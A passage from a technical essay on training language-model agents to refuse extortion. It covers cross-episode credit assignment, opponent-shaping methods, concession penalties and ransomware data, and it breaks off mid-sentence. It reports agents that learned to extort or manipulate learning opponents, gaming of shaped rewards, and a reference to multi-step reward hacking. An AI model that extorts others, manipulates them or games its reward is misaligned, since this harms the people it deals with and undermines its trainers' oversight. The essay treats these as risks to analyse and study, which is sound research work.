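Refusing a threat costs 50 and saves 200, and only COALA-PG keeps that ratio. If training assigns credit along only one copy in a batch of size B, it weighs the full cost of 50 against a saving of about 200/B. With a batch of 1,000, that is a thousandth of the true saving. Refusing looks worthwhile only if B is less than 4.

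The totals for the batch match the two terms of the true slope. With p as the parameter, the COALA-PG credit for the current episode adds up to −25, the response term at p = 0.5, and the credit for the next batch adds up to +100, the threat-rate term. Credit along one copy would give −25 and about +0.1.

The saving from refusing in the last batch falls after the meta-episode ends, so the meta-episode must be long enough for the savings from earlier batches to outweigh the losses from refusing in every batch. With two batches at p = 0.5, the total slope of the loss is −25 − 25 + 100 = +50, and the update favours refusing. If the agent always concedes, each batch contributes −45 and each saving +80, so two batches give −10 and the update still favours conceding, while three give +25. Three batches are enough at any value of p if threateners react by the next batch. If they took ten batches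 to react, the meta-episode would need 23.

A developer couldn't get the same result by adding the next batch's average loss to each answer's score and then using GRPO. Every answer in the batch would get the same addition, so GRPO would remove it when subtracting the group's average. The useful information is in the differences between batches, since a batch with more refusals tends to be followed by one with fewer threats. The effect of a single refusal is far too small to see among ordinary variation, but an update that compares many batches can find the trend.

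### What happened in the experiments

Meulemans and colleagues tested the method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Weis and colleagues later used. Each meta-episode had 16 copies and 20 episodes of 10 rounds, so the naive learner updated up to 20 times before the agent updated once. The agent was a small recurrent network whose memory covered all its past episodes in the same copy.

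Against naive learners, the COALA-PG agents learned to extort. They rarely defected at the start of a meta-episode, while the opponent was learning to cooperate, and then exploited it towards the end. Agents that used M-FOS defected from the beginning and earned less. Credit along one copy gave the same result. All the agents had the same architecture, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Lu and colleagues had reached cooperation with M-FOS, but with much simpler policies and exact calculations of the expected return.

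An agent that knows the meta-episode is about to end has less reason to protect its reputation, as in the chain-store game. The same training could therefore produce a model that refuses threats early in a meta-episode and concedes near the end. A developer could make the end unpredictable, or hide from the model how many episodes have passed.

In a mixed pool, where agents met naive learners 75% of the time and other learning agents otherwise, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, while agents using either of the other rules ended up defecting. Cooperation also failed when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, which left the agents unable to observe how an opponent's learning responds to their behaviour. A COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent paired in a mixed pool both averaged about 0.85 per round, close to the 1 that full cooperation would give.

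A second experiment used CleanUp-lite, a game on a small grid with a river and an orchard. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and each agent would rather the other did it. An agent can also "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps. COALA-PG agents taught naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap them less often. The naive learners also earned more than they did against agents using the other rules.

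This is the closest these experiments come to deterring harm, but zapping isn't a demand backed by harm, and the experiment doesn't isolate which of the agent's actions reduced the zapping. It does show that a policy gradient can reward an agent for changing how often others harm it, provided the credit extends past the update in which the others change.

### From M-FOS to learned update rules

Opponent shaping is research on influencing how other agents learn. LOLA, an early method published in 2018, calculates how the agent's policy will affect the opponent's next update and differentiates through that update. It requires knowing the opponent's learning rule and parameters, and it predicts only a little way ahead. A developer could use it if they had an accurate mathematical model of threateners.

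M-FOS removed the need for that model by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as the environment. An outer agent chooses or adjusts the policy that an inner agent plays in each episode, and receives the total reward over many episodes. SHAPER, from 2024, combined the two agents into one recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. It trained this network by evolutionary search, which compares the total results of slightly different networks and so avoids dividing up the credit. COALA-PG kept the single network and derived a policy gradient to train it.

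Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi extended this work to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). The software library they started from could only treat each response as a separate episode, so they wrote their own version of the training algorithm.

The ShapeLLM method divides training into trials. In each trial, two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, play five parallel games of five episodes, with 20 rounds per episode. One copy, the naive learner, updates after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only at the end of the trial, to maximize its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, which gives it some record of how its opponent is changing.

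In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners always ended up defecting, for a reward of 1 each. A shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, even though the opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. Shapers cooperated for longer with opponents that were initially less cooperative, much as a manipulator might reward first and punish later.

The chicken game in the same paper is closer to a threat. Each player can swerve or go straight, and both do badly if neither swerves. In pairs of naive learners, one player ended up going straight and the other swerving, with the roles varying between runs. The shaper learned early in training to go straight, and the opponent adapted by swerving, so the shaper averaged 2.98 and the opponent 1.01. The shaper benefited from going straight because its own update came only after the opponent had changed. A target that refuses threats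 likewise needs to update only after the threatener has changed.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that the running count alone doesn't cause the exploitation by giving a similar summary to an agent that updated after every episode. They tested only one small model, in simple two-action games where it answers with a single token. When they rewarded a shaper for mutual cooperation, its opponent learned to cooperate too, and changing how the opponent learned raised both agents' rewards.

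All of these methods train a network that plays the game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, instead trained a network that updates the agent's policy. Their method, DUOS, uses the agent's own record of each match to compute how much to change its probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained the network to maximize the agent's total return over a lifetime of 100 matches, against a mixture of naive learners, copies of the agent and opponents with fixed strategies. At deployment, DUOS doesn't need the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule.

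In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner playing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues held DUOS's final policy fixed and replayed the matches from the beginning, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1%. DUOS's exploitation of the naive learner therefore depends on how DUOS changes its behaviour over time. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

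DUOS ranked first on average across five games in a tournament against earlier methods. Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of COALA-PG, trained only against naive learners, came last in the prisoner's dilemma. That is weak evidence against COALA-PG, because Meulemans and colleagues had found that training required a mixed pool of opponents. DUOS failed to shape opponents in a more complicated game about collecting coins, where its learned rule was almost identical to plain REINFORCE. The training objective covered a whole lifetime there too, but the rule could only scale an ordinary update up or down, which limited what it could learn.

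Another line of research adds a term to the credit for each action instead of waiting for later episodes. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula called Advantage Alignment, which multiplies how well things have gone for the agent so far by how much its present action helps the other player. The formula rewards helping the other player if things have gone well and hurting them if things have gone badly. A threat makes things go badly for the agent, and a refusal hurts a threatener who loses by carrying out the threat, so the formula would give the refusal extra credit in the same episode.

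That makes the credit immediate, but the formula requires an estimate of the threatener's payoffs. It could also reward other harm to the threatener, including retaliation that goes far beyond refusal. Duque and colleagues did not study threats, but they applied the formula in a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk, where their agents ended up with more total wealth than agents that used a standard algorithm.

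### What the wider credit costs

Extending credit across episodes slows learning, because the agent has to keep its weights fixed while others react. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a COALA-PG agent played 128 meta-episodes of 3,200 rounds per update, or about 410,000 rounds, while the naive learners updated after every 160 rounds. In one of the CleanUp-lite experiments, a COALA-PG agent took about 105 million steps per update.

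Language-model episodes take much more computation. At the 131,000 tokens per episode that Zhang cites for software engineering, a meta-episode of three batches of 1,000 episodes would use almost 400 million tokens, and comparing different batches requires more than one meta-episode. A developer could teach a model about threats on shorter tasks, but would then rely on the habit carrying over to longer ones.

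The environment also has to contain threateners who adapt during training, quickly enough for the benefit of refusing to appear before the meta-episode ends. Meulemans and colleagues found that naive learners starting from scratch in CleanUp-lite would improve too slowly to be useful, so in some experiments they initialized the learners with the weights of an already capable agent.

Which side adapts faster also matters. Every successful shaper in these experiments updated more slowly than its opponent or played against an opponent that responded to its present behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to test COALA-PG agents against LOLA agents, because LOLA agents learn at the same speed as naive learners and would be extorted in the same way. If the target of a threat updated after every batch and the threatener after every 20 batches, the same method would probably train the threatener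 to extort and the target to give in.

Some opponents won't adapt at all. Lee and colleagues ran a chicken tournament in which a player that goes straight gets 4 if the other swerves, the one that swerves gets 1, and both get 0 if neither swerves. SHAPER and M-FOS went straight and DUOS didn't yield, so they mostly crashed. DUOS still came third overall, but it would have done better against these opponents by swerving. Lee and colleagues suspect that SHAPER and M-FOS learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners. A model that learned to refuse threats from simulated threateners who back down might similarly keep refusing real threateners who never back down.

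The most serious drawback of crediting an agent with reward from later episodes is that this reinforces any behavior that raises that reward, not just refusing threats. COALA-PG agents learned to extort naive learners because this raised their total reward, and the shapers in the language-model experiments did the same. An agent that learns to refuse threats this way could therefore also learn to make them.

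Krueger and colleagues show a less obvious form of the problem in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. The recommender learns only to predict which article a user will click on. Adding population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change more and the mix of users change faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

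Context swapping didn't prevent this. The copies of the simulation had diverged, so what worked in one didn't necessarily work in another, and without selection, rotating the recommenders mostly made learning harder. A developer therefore can't assume that swapping will remove the unwanted incentives, even if it did in simpler tests.

A developer could instead count only some later benefits. For example, they could keep the ordinary score for each task and add only the losses from threats in later batches, leaving out later sales, ratings and customer numbers. This would remove the reward for steering customers towards easier tasks. It would still reward anything that makes threats less frequent, such as ending conversations with angry customers before they can make a threat.

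## What should a refusal be compared with?

A refusal's score depends on whether the learner compares the loss from refusing with the average loss after a threat, the loss from conceding to the same threat, or the loss under a different policy. In the running example, threateners react to the learner's policy rather than to single answers, so only a comparison between policies includes the threats that refusing prevents.

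### The average outcome after a threat

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from each return, usually the average return from the agent's current state. At p = 0.5, the average loss after a threat is 125, so a refusal counts as 25 worse than average and a concession as 25 better, as with the exact critic described earlier.

The baseline makes the estimated slope less noisy. Without it, each concession contributes 200 to the estimate and each refusal contributes −300, so the average of −50 per threat is small compared with the individual contributions. With it, a concession contributes 2 × (100 − 125) = −50 and a refusal contributes −2 × (150 − 125) = −50, so every threatened episode gives the same estimate.

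The average is still −50 because the baseline is the same for both answers. It is multiplied by 2 in half of the threats and by −2 in the other half, so it cancels. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a baseline which depends only on the state leaves the gradient unbiased. This is usually desirable, but here it also means that a baseline can't credit a refusal with the threats it prevents, because any allowance for them that doesn't depend on the answer cancels too. For example, if a developer used 62.5, the average loss over all episodes including the quiet ones, the average contribution would still be −50 per threat.

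GRPO's group average has the same limit, because when a prompt contains a threat, GRPO compares only answers given after the threat has arrived.

### The other answer to the same threat

A learner could instead estimate what would have happened if it had given the other answer. Zhang defines credit as the expected difference in return between the action taken and a reference action, starting from the same situation. This difference depends on which policy the agent follows afterwards, how many steps count and which random events stay the same, so the definition must specify them. Pignatelli and colleagues found that researchers describe credit in much the same words but use different formulas for it. For threats, it matters most whether the threateners' behaviour can change.

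Researchers who train teams of agents have long used such comparisons. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards, which give each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. Another version replaces the agent's action with a default one. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out that this takes an extra simulation for every agent. Its method, COMA, avoids the simulations by training one critic on all the agents' actions. For each agent, COMA averages the critic's estimates over the actions that agent could have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

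Suppose 1,000 copies of a model form a team, and one of them refuses a threat. If it had conceded and nothing else had changed, the team would have lost 50 less. A difference reward therefore penalizes the refusal by 50, and COMA penalizes it by 25 because it compares the refusal with an average of refusing and conceding. Neither method gives the refusal any credit for deterrence, because both hold the threats fixed.

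The developer could continue the calculation into the next batch. If threateners react to the last batch's answers, this adds the saving of 200 that COALA-PG credits to a refusal. But in the running example they react to p, and changing one answer doesn't change p, so the deterrence benefit would still be zero however many batches the calculation covered.

Even a perfect simulation of the alternative gives, on average, the same credit as the baseline. *DeltaTrace* (2026) shows that if the agent's later policy stays fixed, the expected difference in return between an action and a reference action drawn from the same policy equals the action's advantage. At p = 0.5, a refusal is therefore still 25 worse than average.

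These methods can improve precision. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions with a search tool. They re-ran episodes with one decision changed and all the later random numbers the same, so that any difference in the result came from that decision. With this method, 6.9% of credits had the wrong sign, compared with 21.7% when the re-runs drew new random numbers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 42.7% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 37.4% with GRPO. The method generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but GRPO with twice as many tokens reached only 38.1%.

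If a developer applied this method to a threat, each pair would compare refusing with conceding to the same threat, and conceding would score exactly 50 higher every time. Quiet episodes would contribute nothing, because they contain no answer to change. The developer would estimate the same quantity more reliably, but that quantity leaves out the prevented threats.

Other methods start from an outcome and estimate how much an earlier action contributed to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) introduced this approach, and *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) refined it. These methods divide the probability of an outcome after a given action by its overall probability under the policy, then subtract 1. In the earlier example of two encounters with one threatener, the second threat has a probability of 0.9 after a concession and 0.1 after a refusal.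 At p = 0.5, its overall probability is 0.5. Conceding therefore contributes 0.9/0.5 − 1 = +0.8 to the second threat, and refusing contributes −0.8.

This method can credit a refusal with preventing a threat, even after an episode in which the agent conceded, because it calculates contributions for both answers. But if threateners react to the policy, the second threat is equally likely after either answer, so both contributions are zero.

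Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, tried to separate skill from luck by dividing an episode's result among its actions according to how much each affected it. They prove that training on these credits gives the same expected gradient and the same best policy as training on the original rewards. In their model of an environment, the first state depends only on a random draw, so a threat at the start of an episode counts as bad luck. But at p = 0.5 in the running example, four threats in five arrive only because the agent sometimes concedes.

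Little of this literature deals with others changing their behaviour in response to the agent. Of 42 papers on language models that Zhang audited in full, only 7 had a method that addressed how one agent's action changes what another does next.

### Another policy

To count the prevented threats, a developer has to compare two policies, each with the threats that it attracts.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | Result for refusing |
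| --- | --- | --- |
| With the average loss after a threat, at p = 0.5 | The threat | 25 worse per threat |
| With conceding to the same threat | The threat | 50 worse per threat |
| Always refusing with always conceding | The pool of potential threateners | 75 better per episode |

The gain of 75 is the difference between losing 90 and losing 15. It appears only if the developer averages over all episodes, including those without a threat. If the developer counted only episodes with a threat, refusing would still lose 150 and conceding would lose 100.

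Nobody can observe the same threateners facing both policies at once, so the developer has to estimate the difference by experiment. For example, the developer can randomly divide potential threateners into groups, give each group its own version of the agent with a fixed policy, and compare the groups' average loss per episode after the threateners have had time to react.

The groups should run at the same time, because threats can become more or less common for unrelated reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies settings where both a model's predictions and outside causes change the data, so the best model keeps changing. Suppose a developer tested an always-conceding agent one year and an always-refusing agent the next. If a crime wave had meanwhile raised the refusing agent's threat rate from 0.1 to 0.6, that agent would lose 90 per episode, and the two policies would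 look equally good.

Threateners may also adapt gradually. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on models that influence what they predict, describes a framework by Brown and colleagues in which people adjust step by step after each new deployment. Suppose an agent that has always conceded to a group starts refusing. The group's threat rate starts at 0.9 and each week closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.1. After two weeks, the agent still loses about 92 per episode, slightly more than it would by conceding. After ten weeks it loses about 28, and after twenty about 16.

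A two-week trial would therefore favour conceding. If results were averaged over the whole trial, refusing would match conceding only after about six weeks, so the developer should leave the early weeks out of the comparison.

Threateners may also hear what happens in other groups. Suppose half the groups face an agent that always refuses and half face one that always concedes. Threateners who judge by what they hear from all the groups would then expect any agent to concede half the time.

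| Share of threateners who judge by all the groups | Loss per episode, always refusing | Loss per episode, always conceding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 15 | 90 |
| 25% | 30 | 80 |
| 50% | 45 | 70 |
| 75% | 60 | 60 |
| 100% | 75 | 50 |

Leakage makes refusing look worse than it is. If three-quarters of threateners judge by all the groups, the measured benefit of refusing disappears. If all of them do, every group receives the same number of threats, and the experiment again compares two answers to the same threat. In a simulation, a developer can prevent leakage by giving each group its own memory. With real people, the developer could release the versions under different names or in different countries, but people could still share what they learn on an online forum.

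Threateners who know about the experiment could also try to influence it. Mandal notes that opponents may respond adversarially when a learner changes its policy. A gang that profits from an agent that concedes would have a reason to keep threatening the refusing version until the trial ended, even at a loss. This is less of a worry with many small threateners, since each would bear the full loss from its own failed threats but share the benefit with the other threateners.

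### Searching for the best policy

An experiment with two policies doesn't show whether a third would do better. The October 2025 method by Chen and Huang searches for the performatively optimal policy by evaluating every candidate in the environment that the candidate itself produces. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in which to change the policy, raising the probabilities of some actions and lowering others so that they still add up to 1.
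2. Evaluate two policies, one moved slightly in that direction and one moved equally far the opposite way. Their difference in value shows how steep the objective is in that direction.
3. Repeat this for many directions and average the results to estimate the full gradient.
4. Find the most extreme policy that the gradient favours, while keeping every action above a minimum probability, and move the current policy a small part of the way towards it.

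In the running example, the policy can change only by raising or lowering p. With the settings from Chen and Huang's experiment, the policy moves 1% of the way to the extreme in each iteration, and no action's probability can fall below 0.001. Starting from p = 0.5, the first iteration lowers p to about 0.495. After 401 iterations, p is about 0.01 and the agent loses about 16 per episode, close to the minimum of 15. This calculation leaves out their method's bonus for random behaviour, which would keep p higher.

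Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation with five states and four actions, in which both the rewards and the movements between states depended on the policy. They used 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations, for a total of 802,000 policy evaluations. The new method kept improving, but ordinary retraining never moved from its starting policy, which chose every action equally often, because that policy was already stable.

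The simulation calculated the value of each policy without sampling episodes. Sampling would have required a very large number of episodes, because the policies differed by only 0.0001 in each direction. In the running example, agents with p at 0.4999 and 0.5001 differ by 0.015 in average loss, and a developer would need about 150 million episodes of each to measure that difference at two standard errors. Larger steps need fewer episodes but make the gradient estimate less accurate. Chen and Huang's theory also implies that halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many policy evaluations.

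In a simulation, the developer could run fewer episodes by using the same random numbers for both policies, as Surio and colleagues do for single decisions. Suppose agents at p = 0.49 and p = 0.51 meet the same sequence of potential threateners and use the same random numbers to choose their answers. Most episodes then turn out identical, so about 500 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. With separate random draws, the developer would need 15,000 episodes per setting. This method requires control over the threateners' randomness as well as the agent's, so it wouldn't work with real people.

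*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents an algorithm that needs exponentially fewer deployments than earlier work. However, it looks for stable mixtures of models, meaning mixtures for which no other model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. The only stable choice in the running example is always conceding, so the algorithm would use fewer deployments but still arrive at the worst policy in the table.

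### How large an experiment?

The number of episodes a developer needs depends on how different the options are. In the earlier example with batches of 1,000 episodes at p = 0.5, changing one concession to a refusal saves about 200 in the next batch. But that batch's total loss has a standard deviation of about 2,050 from chance alone, and the difference between two such batches has a standard deviation of about 2,900. Detecting the saving at two standard errors would take roughly 840 pairs of batches if the earlier batches were identical apart from the one answer, and about 1,800 pairs if the other answers varied too.

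The variation in the other answers can also help. In batches of 500 threats, the number of concessions varies by about 11, which changes the next batch's loss by about 2,200, as much as the other noise does. A developer who plotted each batch's loss against the previous batch's share of concessions would probably see the trend within 20 batches.

Whole policies are easier to tell apart. The average loss per episode differs by 75 between always refusing and always conceding, and the standard deviation of the loss in a single episode is 45 under the first policy and 30 under the second. If the episodes were independent, three of each would be enough to put the difference above two standard errors.

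Episodes aren't independent if the same group of threateners is behind all of them. One group might contain a determined gang and another might not. More episodes with the same group show more precisely how that group behaves, but not how other groups would have behaved. The number of independent groups therefore limits the evidence.

Suppose the threat rate under any given policy varies by 10 percentage points from group to group, and a developer wants to know whether conceding 10% of the time is worse than never conceding. The true loss per episode is 26.1 for conceding 10% of the time and 15 for never conceding. The developer would need about 16 groups for each policy with 100 episodes per group, and still about 15 with a million episodes per group.

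A few groups per policy are enough when the policies have very different effects. With only one group each, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the policy from an ordinary difference between groups. If the policies made no difference and each had three groups, the refusing groups would still have the three lowest losses one time in 20. With four groups each, they would have the four lowest losses one time in 70.

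Testing policies that are far apart also helps if threateners change their behaviour abruptly. In the earlier case where every potential threatener had the same break-even point, small changes around p = 0.5 favoured conceding, but directly comparing the two extremes would still show a loss of 15 for always refusing and 90 for always conceding.

If one language model plays all the simulated threateners, the groups share that model's habits, and the developer may learn little more from 20 groups than from one. Using several models would help, though they may have learned similar habits from similar text.

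### What kidnappers and ransomware gangs do

These calculations rely on an assumed threat rate, λ(p). The closest thing to a real estimate comes from terrorist kidnappings. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and modelled the number of kidnappings over time. For 2001–2013, they estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the estimate was 26% to 57%.

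In the running example, refusing is the better policy if conceding would raise the number of threats by more than half. The estimates for 2001–2013 are above that threshold, and most of the range for the longer period is below it. But the threshold depends on the invented costs of 100 and 150. When refusing may lead to a hostage's death, it would have to prevent a much larger share of kidnappings to be the better policy.

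The study was also observational. Countries that pay ransoms may differ from others in how many of their citizens work in dangerous places, and a new armed group could both take more hostages and collect more ransoms. Governments often deny having paid, which makes concessions hard to count.

A government's hostage policy is like a language model's policy on threats in that it covers many potential targets, and the hostage suffers from a refusal that protects the others. But a threatener can test a model thousands of times in a day, so the threat rate might respond faster to a model's policy than to a government's.

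Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, provides more cases. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks from 2019 to 2023, using Dutch police records and data from an incident-response firm, and 237 transcripts of negotiations with 23 gangs. They cite one professional negotiator's figures showing that the average payment rose from $6,000 in 2018 to $1.13 million in 2025. This fits the idea that attackers learn who will pay, but the gangs also moved on to larger targets, so we can't attribute the increase to earlier payments.

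Ransomware victims were more likely to pay when attackers demanded a high ransom and then offered a large discount than when they demanded a low, fixed one. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to selection, because attackers tend to negotiate with the victims they expect to pay. Victims with fully recoverable backups paid much less often, and presumably would also have lost less by refusing. Comparing the losses of victims who paid with the losses of those who refused would therefore partly measure the value of backups.

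More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily solve this. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden factor determines the action and the recorded reward is always the same. The records fit a world where the action helps and an equally plausible one where it does harm, so they can't be used to tell even whether the action helps or harms.

Attackers struck again in only about 17 (3.6%) of the cases that Meurs and colleagues studied, too few to show reliably whether victims who paid were more likely to be attacked again. Any deterrence would mostly benefit other organizations, and that benefit can't be measured from records of single attacks. All the victims face the same pool of attackers, as in an experiment where every threatener sees how every group responds.

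Advice for a single victim can leave out deterrence too. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models the bargaining between one attacker and one victim. The attacker's reputation affects its future income, but the model leaves out the victim's future. If attackers reliably unlock files after payment, the victim does best to settle as quickly as possible at the lowest ransom the attacker will accept. Zhang, Shen and colleagues also designed an automated negotiator to speed up settlement. It could reduce the harm from each attack, but quicker and more reliable payments might make attacks more attractive, which a model of one incident can't show.

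*Coping with Digital Extortion* reports an experiment in which people played organizations facing an attacker and decided whether to invest in security and whether to pay ransoms. Some received messages about the benefits of refusing or investing, and others about what people ought to do. The messages could make refusing more appealing, but the attacker responded by demanding less, which made paying more appealing again, so it was hard to reduce the payment rate by much. The paper's estimates depend on a statistical model of how people make mistakes, and participants in an experiment have less at stake than a company that has lost its files.

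The experiment suggests that refusing can reduce the size of demands as well as their number. An attacker could easily find the largest demand a language model accepts by trying different sizes. Suppose the agent in the running example refused any demand above 40 and every threatener responded by demanding 40. Threats would still arrive in 90% of episodes, but the agent would lose an average of 36 per episode instead of 90. A developer who counted only threats would conclude that refusing larger demands had achieved nothing.

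## Can the reward signal itself stand in for prevented threats?

An experiment on whole policies can measure how much refusing saves, but an ordinary training update scores single answers. A developer who has an estimate of the saving could include it in each answer's score. The benefit of refusing would then be rewarded in the same episode as the refusal, so GRPO or any other standard method could learn from it.

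### A penalty for conceding

The simplest version subtracts a penalty, k, from the reward each time the agent gives in to a threat. Conceding then counts as a loss of 100 + k while refusing still counts as a loss of 150, so refusing is better whenever k is above 50. With k at 60, training lowers p until the agent always refuses. The agent then loses 15 per episode and never incurs the penalty.

A penalty that reproduces the true slope of the loss has to equal the cost of the extra threats that one more concession attracts. At p = 0.5, 100 episodes contain 50 threats, so conceding to one more of them raises p by 2 percentage points and brings 1.6 more threats. These cost 125 each on average, or 200 in total. In general,

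k = λ′(p)(150 − 50p)/λ(p),

where λ′(p) is the rate at which threats increase with p, which is 0.8 in the running example.

| Concession probability | Threats per 100 episodes | Extra threats per extra concession | Average loss per threat | Exact penalty k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0 | 10 | 8 | 150 | 1,200 |
| p = 0.5 | 50 | 1.6 | 125 | 200 |
| p = 1 | 90 | 0.89 | 100 | about 89 |

The exact penalty is highest for an agent that rarely concedes, because it faces few threats and a single concession changes its record more.

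In the earlier sample of 100 episodes at p = 0.5, a penalty of 200 for conceding means that each of the 25 concessions contributes 2 × 300 and each of the 25 refusals contributes −2 × 150. The total is 7,500, or 75 per episode, which is the true slope. GRPO doesn't cancel the penalty when it subtracts the group's average, because only the answers that concede receive it.

A penalty of 60 also leads to always refusing, but more slowly. At p = 0.5 it gives a slope of 5 instead of 75.

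With a small penalty, the agent also still gives in to smaller demands. An agent facing a harm of 150 gives in whenever the demand plus k is less than 150, so with k at 60 it accepts any demand below 90. If threateners discover this and ask for 89, they can keep making threats in 90% of episodes, and the agent loses about 80 per episode. To make the agent refuse every demand, k must be at least as large as the harm.

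A penalty can also be too high. In the earlier case where refusing lowers the threat rate only to 0.7, the formula gives a k of about 43 at p = 0 and 22 at p = 1. Both are below 50, so the agent should concede. A developer who set k to 60 would instead train it to refuse.

### Why the penalty can't be harmless

Adding rewards to guide a learner, called reward shaping, can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for moving towards a goal may learn to go round in circles to keep collecting it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is best.

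The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ at 1, the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. If the end of the episode has a potential of zero, everything cancels except −Φ for the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that a shaping reward should add up to zero over any cycle.

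A concession penalty can't be potential-based. Both answers to a threat start from the same state, so the potentials add the same total to each, and conceding still earns 50 more than refusing. If the designer gave the state "has conceded" a potential of −60 and the state "has refused" a potential of 0, the agent would lose 60 when it conceded and get 60 back when the episode ended. If the designer didn't return the 60, the agent would refuse, but the reward would no longer be potential-based.

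Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based may change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter on these results, notes that the proof relies on a condition on the environment's transitions. Such a reward doesn't always change the best policy. In the running example, a penalty of 40 isn't potential-based, but it leaves conceding ahead, at 140 against 150.

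A developer who wants deterrence needs the added reward to change which response is best within the episode, because the current best one is wrong. The theorem's protection against side effects, ordinarily a reason to prefer potential-based rewards, therefore doesn't apply.

Rewarding refusal and punishing concession can both lead the agent to refuse a single threat, but rewarding refusal could also teach it to provoke threats over a long episode. With a bonus of 200 for refusing, the agent would gain a net 50 each time it received a threat and refused it. A penalty for conceding doesn't create this incentive, because the agent still loses 150 when it refuses. However, the agent could avoid the penalty by paying a likely threatener before any threat arrives.

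### Offers, warnings and disguised threats

A person or another model has to decide which messages count as threats before the penalty can apply, and either will make mistakes.

A supplier might write, "Renew by Friday or we'll give your place to another customer." This is an ordinary offer, although it sounds like a threat, because the supplier would give an unrenewed place to another paying customer anyway. Suppose accepting gains the agent 30, the labeller mistakes the offer for a threat with probability f, and the penalty for accepting a threat is k. Accepting then scores 30 − f·k on average and refusing scores 0, so the agent learns to refuse once f·k exceeds 30.

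The labeller will also miss some real threats. If it recognizes a share r of them, the average penalty for conceding is r·k, so refusing earns more reward than conceding only if r·k is above 50.

| Penalty k | Share of threats the labeller must recognize | Share of offers it can mislabel before the agent refuses them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 83% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 15% |
| 1,200 | 4% | 2.5% |

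A small penalty works only if the labeller misses few threats, and a large one only if it rarely mistakes an offer for a threat. For an agent that almost always refuses, the exact penalty is 1,200, which is so large that the labeller can mistake hardly any offers for threats.

This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell which offers the labeller will misread. If it can, it will refuse those and accept the rest. Either way, the lost reward depends on how common offers are. Refusing threats gains 75 per episode in the running example, so an agent that also refused every offer would still gain overall unless it received more than 2.5 offers per episode. A sales agent might easily receive hundreds of offers for every threat.

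Warnings are harder because heeding one has the same payoffs as conceding to a threat. Suppose a researcher tells a company that criminals will exploit a flaw in its server. Repairing the flaw costs 100, and an attack would cost 150. The researcher won't carry out the attack, and the flaw exists whether or not the company listens, so the correct penalty for repairing it is zero. If a labeller mistakes the message for a threat and penalises the repair by 60, the agent learns to ignore the warning and loses an extra 50. People may then stop sending warnings, although the attacks will continue.

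But a threatener can word a threat as a warning. If threateners learn to do this well enough that the labeller catches only half of their threats, a penalty of 60 averages out to 30 and the agent concedes. A penalty of 200 would still average 100, which is enough to make the agent refuse. No penalty works against implicit extortion, which leaves nothing to label.

### An overseer who judges the rule

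A designer can reward the agent for choosing the answer a particular rule recommends, regardless of what happens afterward. The rule can be based on any decision theory, including one that compares whole policies. The agent then only has to learn which answers score well, and doesn't need to understand deterrence.

An overseer could read each threat and score the agent's answer. If the overseer takes the threat as given, conceding scores −100 and refusing scores −150. If the overseer instead asks what would happen if every copy of the model always gave this answer, conceding scores −90 and refusing scores −15. The agent would learn to concede in the first case and to refuse in the second, although the overseer wants to minimize losses in both.

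The overseer also has to avoid grading by results, because those would favour conceding.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method with a similar requirement for a different reason. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximizes

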